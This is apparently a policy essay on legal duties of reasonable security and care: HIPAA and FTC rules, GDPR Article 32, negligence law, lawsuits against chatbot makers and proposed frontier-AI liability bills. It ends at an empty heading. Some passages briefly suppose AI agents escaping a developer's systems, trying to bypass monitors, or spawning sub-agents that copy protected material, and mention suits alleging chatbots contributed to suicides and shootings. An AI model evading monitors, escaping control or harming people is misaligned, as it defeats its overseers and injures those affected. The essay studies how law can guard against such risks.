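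The health privacy rules required hospitals to implement "a mechanism" to encrypt patient data. M.D. Anderson had an encryption policy, gave staff a tool for encrypting portable devices and trained them to use it, and the court found that this counted as a mechanism. Mintz's *Fifth Circuit Vacates $4.3M HIPAA Penalty* (2021) explains that the rule did not specify how effective the mechanism had to be. The hospital's documents showed that it wanted stronger encryption, but WilmerHale's *Fifth Circuit Issues Landmark HIPAA Decision That Will Impact Future OCR Investigations* (2021) reports that this did not put it in breach.

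*Why this case doesn't mean game over for HIPAA data security enforcement*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, objects that the court focused on the word "mechanism" and ignored "implement". The administrative judge had found only "half-hearted and incomplete efforts" to carry out the policy. The hospital did not begin mass encryption of its laptops until May 2012, after a thief had taken the one that held almost 30,000 people's data. This criticism is persuasive, because under the SEC's rule for investment advisers, a firm that adopts a policy but carries it out in only some of its offices has not implemented it.

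The court also rejected the charge that the hospital had unlawfully disclosed the data, holding that HHS had to show that someone outside the hospital had received it. Jenner & Block's *Fifth Circuit Vacates $4.3M in HIPAA Civil Penalties* finds it difficult to imagine a theft in which HHS could prove that, because thieves rarely disclose what they have read. The size of the fine was also a problem. Justia's *University of Texas M.D. Anderson Cancer Center* (2021) notes that HHS conceded during the case that it could not defend more than $450,000. TeachPrivacy thought the opinion exposed flaws in how HHS enforced the rules but overreached in places.

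An AI statute that required developers to "implement a mechanism to monitor AI agents" could fail in the same way, because a developer that monitored only half of its agents could cite *M.D. Anderson*. The drafters would do better to say "monitor all agents that can change the company's code", or to add that the mechanism must be reasonably designed to catch the behaviour they are worried about.

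### The Safeguards Rule

The FTC did roughly that for financial firms later in 2021. Its Safeguards Rule covers non-bank financial businesses such as lenders, mortgage brokers, tax preparers and car dealers that arrange loans. From 2003 the rule required a written security program suited to the firm's size, its activities and the sensitivity of its data, but left the program's contents almost entirely to the firm.

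The amended rule keeps that flexible duty and adds specific requirements. Firms must encrypt all customer information, both in storage and when they send it over outside networks. The word "all" leaves much less room for the argument that succeeded in *M.D. Anderson*. Firms must also use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. They must keep an inventory of their data and systems, record what users do, and delete customer information within two years of last using it unless they have a reason to keep it. A firm that doesn't monitor its systems continuously must run a penetration test every year and scan for vulnerabilities every six months. Firms with data on fewer than 5,000 consumers are exempt from some of these duties.

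The list has exceptions. If encryption is infeasible, a firm may use another effective control, provided that the employee in charge of its security program approves it. In Illuminate's case, the FTC makes that decision. Leaving the decision to firms is practical when the rule covers thousands of car dealers, because the FTC would struggle to review all their requests. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so an agency could decide each request itself.

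The commissioners approved the amendments by three votes to two. The dissenters, Noah Phillips and Christine Wilson, objected that the new requirements took away the old rule's flexibility without enough evidence that they would reduce breaches. Their concern is reasonable, because a firm with a fixed budget may spend it on the listed controls and neglect a larger, unlisted risk. But the general duty still applies to that risk. The list mainly prevents disputes about basic controls, which security specialists had largely agreed on by 2021. AI safety specialists agree on much less, so a first list for developers would have to be shorter.

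### Lists that other people wrote

Regulators and legislatures have borrowed from other sources to make the duty of reasonableness more specific without writing detailed regulations. One source is the FTC's own settlements. Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argued in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014) that these settlements work much like judge-made law. Few privacy cases had reached a judgment, but lawyers studied the FTC's complaints and advised clients to avoid the faults they described. The duty became more definite as the same faults recurred.

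The Third Circuit accepted part of this argument. It thought complaints could help a company foresee liability, but that consent orders gave little guidance on what Section 5 requires, because companies admit no liability in them and the orders mostly concern future conduct. Sperry (2020), in *The FTC Still Has a Long Way to Go*, is more critical and thinks *LabMD* put the agency on notice to reconsider how it develops and substantiates its claims. Solove and Hartzog are right about how companies behave, but that does not show that the FTC's view of reasonable security is correct, since an unchallenged complaint is only one side's account. The SEC's settlements have the same weakness.

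California law already required companies to use reasonable security when Kamala Harris, then the state's attorney general, published a report on data breaches in February 2016. In it she endorsed twenty controls from the Center for Internet Security, a specialist non-profit organisation. She called them a minimum and wrote that failing to implement all the controls that apply to an organisation "constitutes a lack of reasonable security". The second control is to keep track of software and block unauthorised programs, which would have covered LimeWire. The report did not bind courts, but it showed companies what the state's chief enforcer would look for.

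A 2018 Ohio statute uses the same list in the opposite way, to give companies a safe harbor against certain private suits over data breaches. A company has a defense if its written security program reasonably conforms to one of several recognised frameworks, including the Center's controls and the cybersecurity framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. When the publisher revises a framework, the company has a year to conform to the revision. The statute expressly sets no minimum standard, so a company that follows none of the frameworks does not violate it.

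In California, then, the controls are a minimum, and a company that meets them could still be acting unreasonably. In Ohio, a company that meets them has a defense even if a court might have expected more, and one that falls short may still persuade a court that its security was reasonable. A legislature that adopts an outside standard for AI has to choose between these effects. California's approach is safer while standards for dangerous capabilities are immature, because a company that omits an important safeguard is not protected just because the standard omitted it too. Ohio's gives companies a stronger incentive to adopt a standard early. The FTC's 2015 settlement with Wyndham also contained a safe harbor, which treated the company as meeting the order's main security requirement if it obtained certain certifications of compliance.

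### Europe's duty of appropriate security

Article 32 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, requires organisations that handle personal data to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to ensure a level of security suited to the risk. They must consider the state of the art, the cost of the measures, the nature and purposes of the processing, and how likely and severe any harm to people might be. The article gives examples, such as encryption, the ability to restore data after an incident, and regular testing of whether the safeguards work, but requires these only "as appropriate".

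Because Article 32 refers to the state of the art, the duty becomes more demanding as technology improves, without any amendment. A company can't defend old encryption by showing that it was good when installed. The reference to cost can make the duty less demanding, so a village sports club can spend less than a hospital. Following an approved code of conduct counts in a company's favor but does not prove compliance, so Article 32 has no safe harbor like Ohio's.

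The EU's Court of Justice interpreted the article in December 2023, in case C-340/21. Hackers had broken into the systems of Bulgaria's tax agency and published information on more than six million people. One of those people sought about €510 in compensation for her fear that someone would misuse her data. A Bulgarian court dismissed her claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency's security was inadequate.

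The Court of Justice held that a breach does not by itself prove that the measures were inappropriate. The GDPR requires organisations to manage risk, which no system eliminates. National courts must examine the measures and how the organisation carried them out, and may not simply accept that it followed some procedure. But the Court also held that the organisation, not the victim, must prove that its measures were appropriate, because the GDPR's principle of accountability requires organisations to be able to demonstrate their compliance. The Court added that an expert's report is neither always necessary nor always sufficient as proof.

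The United Kingdom kept a version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and a recent penalty shows how its regulator decides what security is appropriate. In October 2025 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined the outsourcing company Capita £14 million over the theft of 6.6 million people's data. The breach began in March 2023, when an employee unintentionally downloaded a malicious file. Capita's systems raised an alert within ten minutes, but the company took 58 hours to isolate the device, when its own target was one hour. By then the intruder had moved into other parts of the network.

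Guidance from the National Cyber Security Centre, a government body, and established industry standards already recommended limiting administrators' accounts so that an intruder who captures one cannot use it everywhere. Capita had not done so, although people had flagged the weakness at least three times. It had tested some systems for weaknesses only when it installed them. Its security team was understaffed and had missed its response targets for months. The ICO thus judged Capita against published guidance, earlier warnings and the company's own targets. It had first proposed a fine of £45 million and reduced it after Capita made representations. Capita accepted liability and agreed not to appeal.

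Each of those comparisons could be made against a frontier developer that left an alert about a misbehaving agent unanswered for 58 hours. Relevant published guidance would be the hardest to find, because governments and standards bodies have written far more about administrators' accounts than about agents.

### Who has to prove adequacy

American and European regulators expect similar security from companies. They differ more over what happens when the evidence is unclear. The table shows who must prove what in the proceedings described above.

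| Proceeding | Who has the burden | What they have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| FTC case over an unfair practice | FTC | The company's security fails the three-part test |
| Contempt of an order the FTC has won in court | FTC, by clear and convincing evidence | The company disobeyed a specific command |
| HHS penalty for disclosing health data, under *M.D. Anderson* | HHS | Someone outside the organisation received the data |
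| Private suit in Ohio where the company claims the safe harbor | The company | Its program reasonably conformed to a listed framework |
| Compensation claim under the GDPR | The company | Its security measures were appropriate |

The European ruling concerned compensation, and claimants must still prove that they suffered damage. In another judgment that month, the Court of Justice held that regulators may fine an organisation only for an intentional or negligent breach. But the principle of accountability applies in regulators' investigations too, so a company that cannot explain its choice of security measures is also at a disadvantage there.

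The burden of proof decides cases in which nobody can establish the truth, and frontier AI would produce many of them. Suppose a developer releases a model after tests that suggest, but do not show, that its safeguards stop people from getting help with a biological weapon, and experts disagree about whether the tests were sufficient. The regulator loses if it has to prove that the safeguards were inadequate, as in the Eleventh Circuit's example, while the developer loses if it has to prove that they were adequate. The developer ran the tests and holds the records, so it can more easily produce whatever evidence exists.

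The main objection to the European approach is that it may demand the impossible, since no set of tests can show that a model will never help a malicious user. The Court of Justice partly answered this objection by requiring proof that measures are appropriate, not perfect. An honest developer could still be unable to prove this if nobody has invented a convincing test for a particular danger, and would then have to delay the release or restrict the model to uses for which it has evidence. American legislators could also place the burden of proof on developers for a civil duty. Ohio's statute already makes a company prove that its security program qualifies for legal protection.

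## Reasonable care in negligence law

The Eleventh Circuit traced the FTC's security standard to negligence law, which lets people sue over harm caused by someone else's carelessness. Negligence law applies to AI developers whether or not a legislature passes an AI statute. Judges would also probably use it to interpret a new duty to take reasonable precautions, because courts were deciding how much care is reasonable long before anyone regulated investment advisers or databases. California's vetoed SB 1047 took its central phrase, "reasonable care", from negligence law.

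### What a plaintiff has to prove

A plaintiff has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it by taking less care than was reasonable, and so caused the plaintiff harm. If one of the delivery company's drivers reads messages at the wheel and narrowly misses a pedestrian, he has been careless, but the pedestrian has no claim because she is unhurt. By contrast, a firm can violate the SEC's compliance rule without harming anyone.

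The damage usually has to be physical injury or harm to property. Many US courts reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, so a shop that lost a week's sales because an AI-assisted attack cut off the power might recover nothing.

Causation requires comparing what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had been careful. *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, illustrates this. In January 1944 two men from a tug carelessly adjusted the lines that held a barge, the *Anna C*, to a pier in New York harbour. The barge broke loose and drifted into a tanker. The tanker's propeller made a hole in the barge, which sank with its cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier.

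Judge Learned Hand held that the attendant's absence did not cause the collision, because the two men would have ignored any protest from him. But an attendant on board would have found the leak and called for help, and nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat. The barge's owner was therefore entitled to full compensation for the collision but only two-thirds of the further loss from the sinking.

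### The Hand formula

Hand also had to decide whether it was careless to leave the barge unattended. He wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (*P*), the injury it would then do (*L*) and the burden of adequate precautions (*B*). The owner was liable if *B* was less than *P* × *L*. Hand put no figures into the formula. He reasoned that careless work was likely because tugs were constantly moving barges around a crowded wartime harbour during short January days. He thought it fair to require the owner to keep someone aboard during working hours.

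Economists, and many judges, apply the formula to one precaution at a time. In this marginal form, *B* is the cost of the next precaution, and Δ*P*, the resulting reduction in probability, replaces *P*. Reasonable care requires the precaution if *B* < Δ*P* × *L*.

Suppose a developer could delay a release for more testing, at a cost of $20 million, to reduce the chance of a $50 billion loss. If the testing cut that chance by 0.1 percentage points, it would be worth $50 million, and reasonable care would require it. A cut of only 0.01 percentage points would be worth $5 million, so the developer could release the model without the testing. The break-even point is a cut of 0.04 percentage points, or 1 chance in 2,500.

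Nobody can measure such a probability well enough to know which side of that line it falls on. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of thousands of fires, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes. Two competent experts could easily differ by a factor of ten, and the verdict would then depend on which of them the jury believed. The jury would also judge after a disaster, when hindsight bias makes it look more predictable than it was.

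Even the cost of the delay is debatable. Sales lost to a competitor hurt the developer but hardly hurt society, while delaying a model that helps doctors could harm the public by more than the developer loses in sales.

The formula gives much clearer answers about cheap precautions. Spending $200,000 to connect a monitor so that it can stop an AI agent is justified if it lowers the probability of the same $50 billion loss by just 1 in 250,000. Experts whose risk estimates differ by a factor of ten could still agree that the developer should have connected the monitor.

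### Common practice

Without reliable probabilities, a jury will often look at what other companies do. Fifteen years earlier, Hand had considered how much this should count. In March 1928 two tugs set out from Norfolk, Virginia, each towing three coal barges to New York, and each lost a barge in a gale off New Jersey. Twice-daily radio weather forecasts would have warned them, and four other tows had taken shelter that afternoon. Both captains owned radio sets, but these did not work, and the tugs' owner had neither supplied nor checked them.

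In *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand (1932) held tugs liable for lacking radios, even though only one company in the trade supplied its tugs with them. A suitable radio was cheap, fairly reliable, and the only way to learn of some dangers. Hand wrote that an entire trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires.

Common practice still counts as evidence. Hand accepted that in most cases reasonable prudence is in fact common prudence, and in *Carroll Towing* he left open whether harbour custom should determine whether an attendant could spend the night ashore. A developer that runs the same tests as its competitors has some evidence of reasonable care, and one that skips a test they all run will struggle to justify the omission.

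Common practice among frontier developers is weak evidence of what is prudent, because it reflects the habits of a few companies racing one another. If one of them showed that it could cheaply monitor every AI agent with access to its code, the others could not defend themselves by pointing out that most companies did no such monitoring.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues from *The T.J. Hooper* that voluntary AI standards, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, already carry some legal force. This is right in that a plaintiff can show a jury the framework and ask why the developer ignored it, but the jury does not have to treat the framework as the measure of reasonable care.

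### Statutes and a developer's own promises

Under a doctrine called *negligence per se*, a plaintiff can use the defendant's violation of a safety statute to prove carelessness if the statute aims to prevent this kind of harm and protects people like the plaintiff. In *The T.J. Hooper*, for example, Judge Learned Hand set aside a law on ships' radios because it concerned transmitters for calling for help, not receivers for hearing forecasts. When the statute does apply, violating it settles the question of breach in many states, while in California it creates a presumption that the defendant can rebut.

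Plaintiffs have already used this doctrine against OpenAI in four of eight early suits over ChatGPT, according to the Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so someone injured after a developer ignored its framework could try the same argument. The developer would probably answer that the legislature left enforcement to the attorney general and did not mean to create a standard for private suits.

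Complying with a safety statute does not by itself prove reasonable care, because most such statutes set only a minimum. A driver who keeps to the 55 mph limit can still be negligent on an icy road. Similarly, a developer that published a weak framework and followed it could satisfy SB 53 and still lose a negligence suit. To that extent, negligence law supplies the adequacy requirement that California and New York left out, though only for people who have already been hurt.

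A published framework can also be evidence. If it lists help with biological weapons among the model's risks, the developer can hardly claim that such help was unforeseeable. If the developer skipped a safeguard promised in the framework, a jury may infer that the developer had considered the safeguard sensible and affordable.

Courts generally treat a company's internal rules as evidence of reasonable care, not as the legal standard, because treating them as the standard would punish companies for setting stricter rules than the law requires. The Fifth Circuit took a similar view when it declined to hold M.D. Anderson's wish for better encryption against the hospital. As under SB 53, developers can reduce their legal exposure by promising less, but a vague framework also gives them less evidence to show a jury in their defence.

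### Obstacles to suing over a catastrophe

A stranger injured by a model's misuse must first show that the developer owed her a duty. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, imposes a duty of reasonable care on anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm, as Mukherjee and Chang (2026) note in *Operational Agency*. On that view, a developer owes a duty to strangers, just as a driver does. But when a plaintiff complains that the defendant failed to control or warn about someone else, courts usually require a special relationship, such as a psychotherapist's with a patient who threatens an identifiable person. Developers will argue that they are accused only of this kind of failure, and plaintiffs will reply that a company that builds and operates a model has created the risk itself.

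Losing control of a dangerous person can also create a duty. In 1970 Britain's highest court held that the government could be liable to a yacht's owner for damage done by young offenders who escaped while their guards were in bed. A developer whose agents broke out of its own systems would be in a similar position to those guards.

If a terrorist uses a model to make a weapon, the developer can also argue that the terrorist's crime, not its own carelessness, legally caused the deaths. This argument is weaker when the crime is the danger that made more care necessary. For example, a hotel that leaves its master keys at the front desk cannot easily avoid liability for a burglary by blaming the burglar. Kierans and colleagues point out that nuclear operators remain liable for harm by third parties if their own security was inadequate, and think AI companies should bear similar responsibility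 for misuse.

A plaintiff may find it harder to prove that more care would have prevented the harm. The attacker may have consulted several models, a textbook and a corrupt laboratory technician, and a refusal from one model might have sent him to another. The developer holds most of the records that could resolve this question.

Autonomous agents also make fault harder to assign. Mukherjee and Chang describe a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates other agents that copy protected material on a large scale. The user gave an innocent instruction, the developer supplied a general-purpose tool, and nobody can sue the software. Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts examine how the agent worked, including its safety features, as evidence of how much care the people behind it took.

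The loss may also exceed what the developer can pay. Suppose the company in the earlier example could pay at most $10 billion of the $50 billion loss. Testing that cut the risk by 0.1 percentage point would be worth $50 million to the public but only $10 million to the company, which would therefore have no financial reason to spend $20 million on it. Congress recognised this problem for nuclear power in 1957, when it passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped liability for an accident at the insurance available to the industry. Kierans and colleagues observe that the cap helps victims get paid quickly but does not limit the harm an accident can do.

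Finally, negligence suits normally begin after the harm. Courts can sometimes order a defendant to act earlier. In April 2026, a woman said her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to plan threats against her, and Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a further hearing in May and to hand over his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. She could identify the man and his account, but someone who fears that the next model could help unknown terrorists has no specific person or account to name.

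### How supporters of tort law reply

Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey argue in a 2024 RAND report, *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, that developers already face substantial liability under existing law if they are careless in building, testing, storing or releasing their models. They accept that courts may treat misuse by third parties very differently from state to state. They see this uncertainty as a reason for caution, because a developer that falls short of the industry's leading safety practices cannot count on winning. They also suggest that companies and industry bodies publish better safety procedures, which plaintiffs could cite against developers that do not use them. This would extend the reasoning of *The T.J. Hooper* to AI without requiring a regulator.

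The law professor Gabriel Weil thinks ordinary negligence is too weak. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposes that courts treat the training and deployment of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. Developers would then pay for the harm they caused, however careful they had been. They, rather than a court, would have to judge whether another month of testing was worthwhile, using their own information.

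Strict liability does not help when the loss would bankrupt the company, so Weil would also use punitive damages in smaller cases. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model helps someone cause $100 million of damage, and that the developer's conduct carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $1 billion, and Weil would have the developer pay at least that much on top of compensation. It would then pay for the catastrophic risk before any catastrophe happened, while it could still afford to.

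Punitive damages are the most direct answer to the problems of timing and bankruptcy, but they face serious legal obstacles. Courts normally reserve them for malicious or reckless conduct. The Supreme Court has also held that few awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional, and the award in the example is ten times. To set the amount, a jury would still need the probability of catastrophe, which would bring back a question that strict liability had removed from another part of the case. Weil also favours compulsory insurance, which would give insurers a reason to inspect developers' safety programs, although insurers have no record of AI catastrophes on which to base their prices.

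### What courts have decided

In the leading early case, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbot Character.AI, along with its founders and Google, after her teenage son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal district court in central Florida, allowed claims for negligence and failure to warn to proceed, according to *How US Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework for AI*. The news site Futurism reported that she dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let Garcia sue on the basis that the chatbot was a defective product. The companies had argued that the chatbot's output was protected speech, but Conway wrote that they had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech."

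Garcia's lawyers welcomed the decision as historic in Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025). It mattered because a ruling that chatbots are pure speech could have ended many suits at the start. But a judge deciding whether to dismiss a claim assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, and one trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges. The parties later agreed to settle, so no jury decided what reasonable care would have required.

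The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. Their complaint says that OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). If they can prove this, it will help their case, just as Knight Capital's use of similar safeguards elsewhere in the firm helped the SEC's.

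In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate *Raine* with eleven other suits. His order, in the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), suspended challenges to the plaintiffs' claims until the court system assigned a judge to the group. The plaintiffs who asked for coordination had told the court that very little appellate authority existed on harm from chatbots. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits against OpenAI in October.

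Other suits raise the question of whether AI developers owe a duty of care to people who don't use their products. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. In a state court lawsuit, her estate describes her as "an innocent third party who never used ChatGPT" (Fortune, 2025). A separate suit on behalf of Soelberg's estate is in federal court. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to stay or dismiss that suit because of the state case. He refused in April 2026, writing that federal courts often decide questions of negligence "about new technology", in a passage quoted by the plaintiffs' law firm, Hagens Berman. His ruling concerned which court should hear the case and did not decide whether OpenAI had been careless.

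OpenAI has disputed that it owed a duty of care in suits over two mass shootings. In one, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI answered that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

OpenAI made a similar argument on 7 December 2026 about the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which eight people died. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, OpenAI denied having a psychotherapist's duty to warn and said that ChatGPT had refused the attacker's prompts more than 1,800 times. The refusals are evidence that a safeguard worked, but they may also help the plaintiffs, who can argue that so many refusals to one user gave OpenAI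 ample warning. Days earlier, a judge had declined to keep all of the attacker's conversations sealed. Lawsuits can therefore reveal evidence that disclosure laws such as SB 53 might not require developers to disclose.

Plaintiffs have also learned from suits against social media companies. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* treats two verdicts against Meta in March 2026, one of them for $6 million, as a model for suing OpenAI. The plaintiffs challenged the design of Meta's products rather than users' posts, which helped them avoid a federal law that shields websites from liability for other people's content.

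All these cases are easier to prove than one over a catastrophe would be, because the victims are few, the attacker or user is known, and a chat log records what the model wrote. A plaintiff suing over an engineered epidemic might not know who caused it or have a chat log.

### Bills that would change the test

The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published a model bill for state legislatures in July 2026 that would remove several of these obstacles. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would make a frontier model a product and its developer the manufacturer. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly. If someone else altered the model, the developer would have to prove that the alteration was substantial and caused the harm. The developer could not rely on changes it should have known a release would make possible,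 so a company that published a model's weights could not easily blame the person who removed the safeguards.

The bill lists what a court should consider in deciding whether a model was defective, including how independent and thorough the testing was before release, how well the developer protected the weights against theft, and whether people could realistically have used the model's shutdown controls in time. Developers would have to keep the relevant records for at least six years, and a court could draw conclusions against a developer that failed to produce them. Complying with regulations or industry practice would not by itself defeat a claim.

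These factors would give a jury more guidance than the phrase "reasonable care" alone. The jury would still have to decide how much testing is enough, since the bill refers to testing "reasonable in scope, rigor, and independence." The bill also would not provide money for damages that a bankrupt developer could not pay, although companies that distributed or deployed the model could share the liability.

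Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would move the law in the other direction. It covers "critical harms", meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer that had published a safety protocol, followed it before release and published a report on the model would be liable for such harm only if it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

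The bill's safe harbor calls for a protocol with only a "high-level summary" of matters such as tests, thresholds and safeguards, and does not require any of them to be good enough. The developer has to follow the protocol only before release, so one that later neglected its promised monitoring might keep its protection. A developer could also qualify by producing a similar protocol and either accepting the EU's safety requirements or giving a federal agency access to its models for testing.

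The bill would give developers certainty and a strong reason to publish protocols, and it would leave them liable for recklessness. But a plaintiff would generally have to show that the developer knew of a serious risk and disregarded it, which is much harder than showing that the developer should have taken more care. Oddly, if a developer's carelessness helped someone release a chemical weapon, the victims could sue for negligence if it injured 99 people but not if it seriously injured 100.

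## How well process duties have worked, and where they have failed

A regulator can win every case it brings under a process-based duty without making anyone safer. The best evidence on whether these duties reduce harm comes from factories and food plants, where pollution and illness are common enough to count. Most of that evidence is favourable, but the best of it concerns laws that asked firms to look for improvements that might also save them money, which is much easier than persuading a company to delay a profitable product.

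### Why a duty to plan might change anything

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer 2003) gives the standard account of when a process-based duty makes sense. Rules that prescribe a technique work well if firms are alike and their technology is stable, and rules that prescribe a result work well if the regulator can measure results cheaply. A duty to plan is most useful when neither condition holds. In meat plants, for example, inspectors used to look at and smell carcasses, which does not reveal bacteria. Laboratory tests do, but perishable meat sometimes has to ship before the results arrive, and plants vary too much for one set of equipment rules.

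Frontier AI fits this account fairly well. The companies resemble one another, but their technology changes quickly, and nobody can measure catastrophic harm in advance. But this shows only that the alternatives are poor. A duty to plan works only if it changes what the firm does, and whether it does depends on what the firm stands to gain.

If planning pays for itself, firms will do it without a law. If a plan would save money but managers wouldn't look for the savings on their own, the law only has to make them look. But if carrying out the plan would cost the firm more than it gains, the regulator also has to enforce the plan. Coglianese and Lazer think the most common case is probably the hardest one, in which a firm has too little reason to plan or to act on its plan.

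Enforcing only the plans that firms choose to make can backfire, as one of their examples shows. A firm sees a 10 percent chance that a study of its plant will reveal a way to save $1 million, so the study is worth $100,000 to it. But if there is also a 10 percent chance that the study will reveal a hazard that the regulator would make the firm spend $2 million to fix, the study's expected value falls to minus $100,000, and the firm is better off skipping it. If the study itself costs $50,000, the firm will do it only if the expected penalty for skipping it exceeds $150,000.

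An AI developer that must postpone a release if it finds a dangerous capability has a reason not to search hard for one. A regulator therefore has to check how thoroughly the developer tested, as well as what it did about the results.

### Planning laws for toxic chemicals

Massachusetts requires large users of toxic chemicals to study their use and write a plan to reduce it. A state-authorised planner must certify the plan, but the firm does not have to carry it out. In one survey, about 80 percent of facilities said they had implemented at least some of the projects they identified. The state partly credited the law for a 41 percent fall in toxic chemical use between 1990 and 1999. However, Coglianese and Lazer note that many New England states had better-than-average declines in toxic emissions even without comparable programs.

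*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) provides a better test because it has a comparison group. Fourteen states adopted such laws in the 1990s and others did not, so Bennear compared changes at plants covered by the laws with changes at the rest, using a sample of just over 31,000 manufacturing plants. The covered plants cut their total toxic releases by more and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. Later reviews usually put the additional reduction at about 30 percent and report that it lasted about six years. The effect may have faded because plants found the cheap improvements in their first few plans.

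One weakness of the figures on releases is that the plants reported them to a federal inventory themselves. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* notes that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify them. States that passed planning laws may also have differed from other states in ways that affected pollution.

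Even so, this is the strongest evidence that a duty to plan can reduce harm. It comes from a favourable setting, because a plant saves money by using less of a chemical, whereas a frontier developer seldom saves money by testing a model for another month.

### Food safety plans

The food industry's version of the duty goes further because firms have to follow their plans. Under Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP), a processor lists what could contaminate its food at each stage and identifies where it can control those hazards. It sets a limit for each of these control points, checks that the limit is met, and decides in advance what to do when a batch fails. A chicken plant might set a minimum cooking temperature, record the temperature of every batch, and hold back any that falls short. The plant chooses its own limits, as brokers do under the SEC's Market Access Rule.

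The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) adopted HACCP for meat and poultry in 1996. Salmonella then became roughly 10 to 60 percent less common, depending on the product, in the meat and poultry USDA sampled. Across the country, the combined incidence of seven bacterial foodborne infections fell 23 percent between 1996 and 2001.

Neither figure has a comparison group, so other changes may explain part of the improvement. For example, the USDA introduced the planning duty together with limits on *Salmonella* and *E. coli* that plants had to meet, and the figures don't show how much each contributed. Coglianese and Crum also cite a 2017 study by Minor and Parrett that linked a later HACCP rule, for fruit juice, to a decrease in illness.

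The figures for chemical accidents are harder to interpret. Damage claims in the industry fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1997, but the main federal rule on managing hazardous processes dates only from 1992, halfway through that period.

### Rare disasters

Researchers can measure the effect of process duties more easily on salmonella infections, which they can count, than on catastrophes that have not happened. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* warns that the effect of safety management duties on rare disasters "may not be provable empirically."

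A decade without a disaster is very weak evidence that a safety duty works. Suppose an industry has a disaster once every 20 years on average, and a new duty halves the risk. The chance of a decade without a disaster rises from about 61 percent to 78 percent, so such a decade is only 1.3 times as likely under this duty as under one that does nothing.

Offshore drilling shows that detailed technical rules can fail too. Before the *Deepwater Horizon* rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 workers, US regulators relied mostly on such rules, and many observers thought they were working well. Critics later blamed the rules for a "compliance mind-set", in which operators completed a checklist and paid too little attention to how separate risks might combine. Regulators had encouraged safety management programs since the mid-1990s and proposed in 2006 to require them, but did not finish the rule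 until six months after the explosion. The case does not show that an earlier requirement would have prevented the disaster.

The National Academies suggest tracking near misses and other warning signs. They do not think such data will always predict disasters well enough to support an enforceable limit, but regulators could use the data to see whether a program is having any effect. For AI, the equivalent might be the number of times a monitor caught an agent trying to bypass a control. A rise in that number would need careful interpretation, because a better monitor would also catch more attempts.

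### When promises change conduct

The US Environmental Protection Agency has long reduced penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. Companies that use this policy commit to police themselves. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied whether they kept that commitment, using 1993 to 2003 data on industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act.

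Facilities were more likely to keep the commitment if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace enforcement that deters violations.

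The finding about threats is somewhat uncertain because companies that volunteer may already be more willing to change. But the result for poor compliers is a problem for any law that relies on self-supervision, which works least well at the companies that most need supervision. A frontier AI law could require more frequent inspections of a developer after it has broken its own framework.

### Cosmetic compliance

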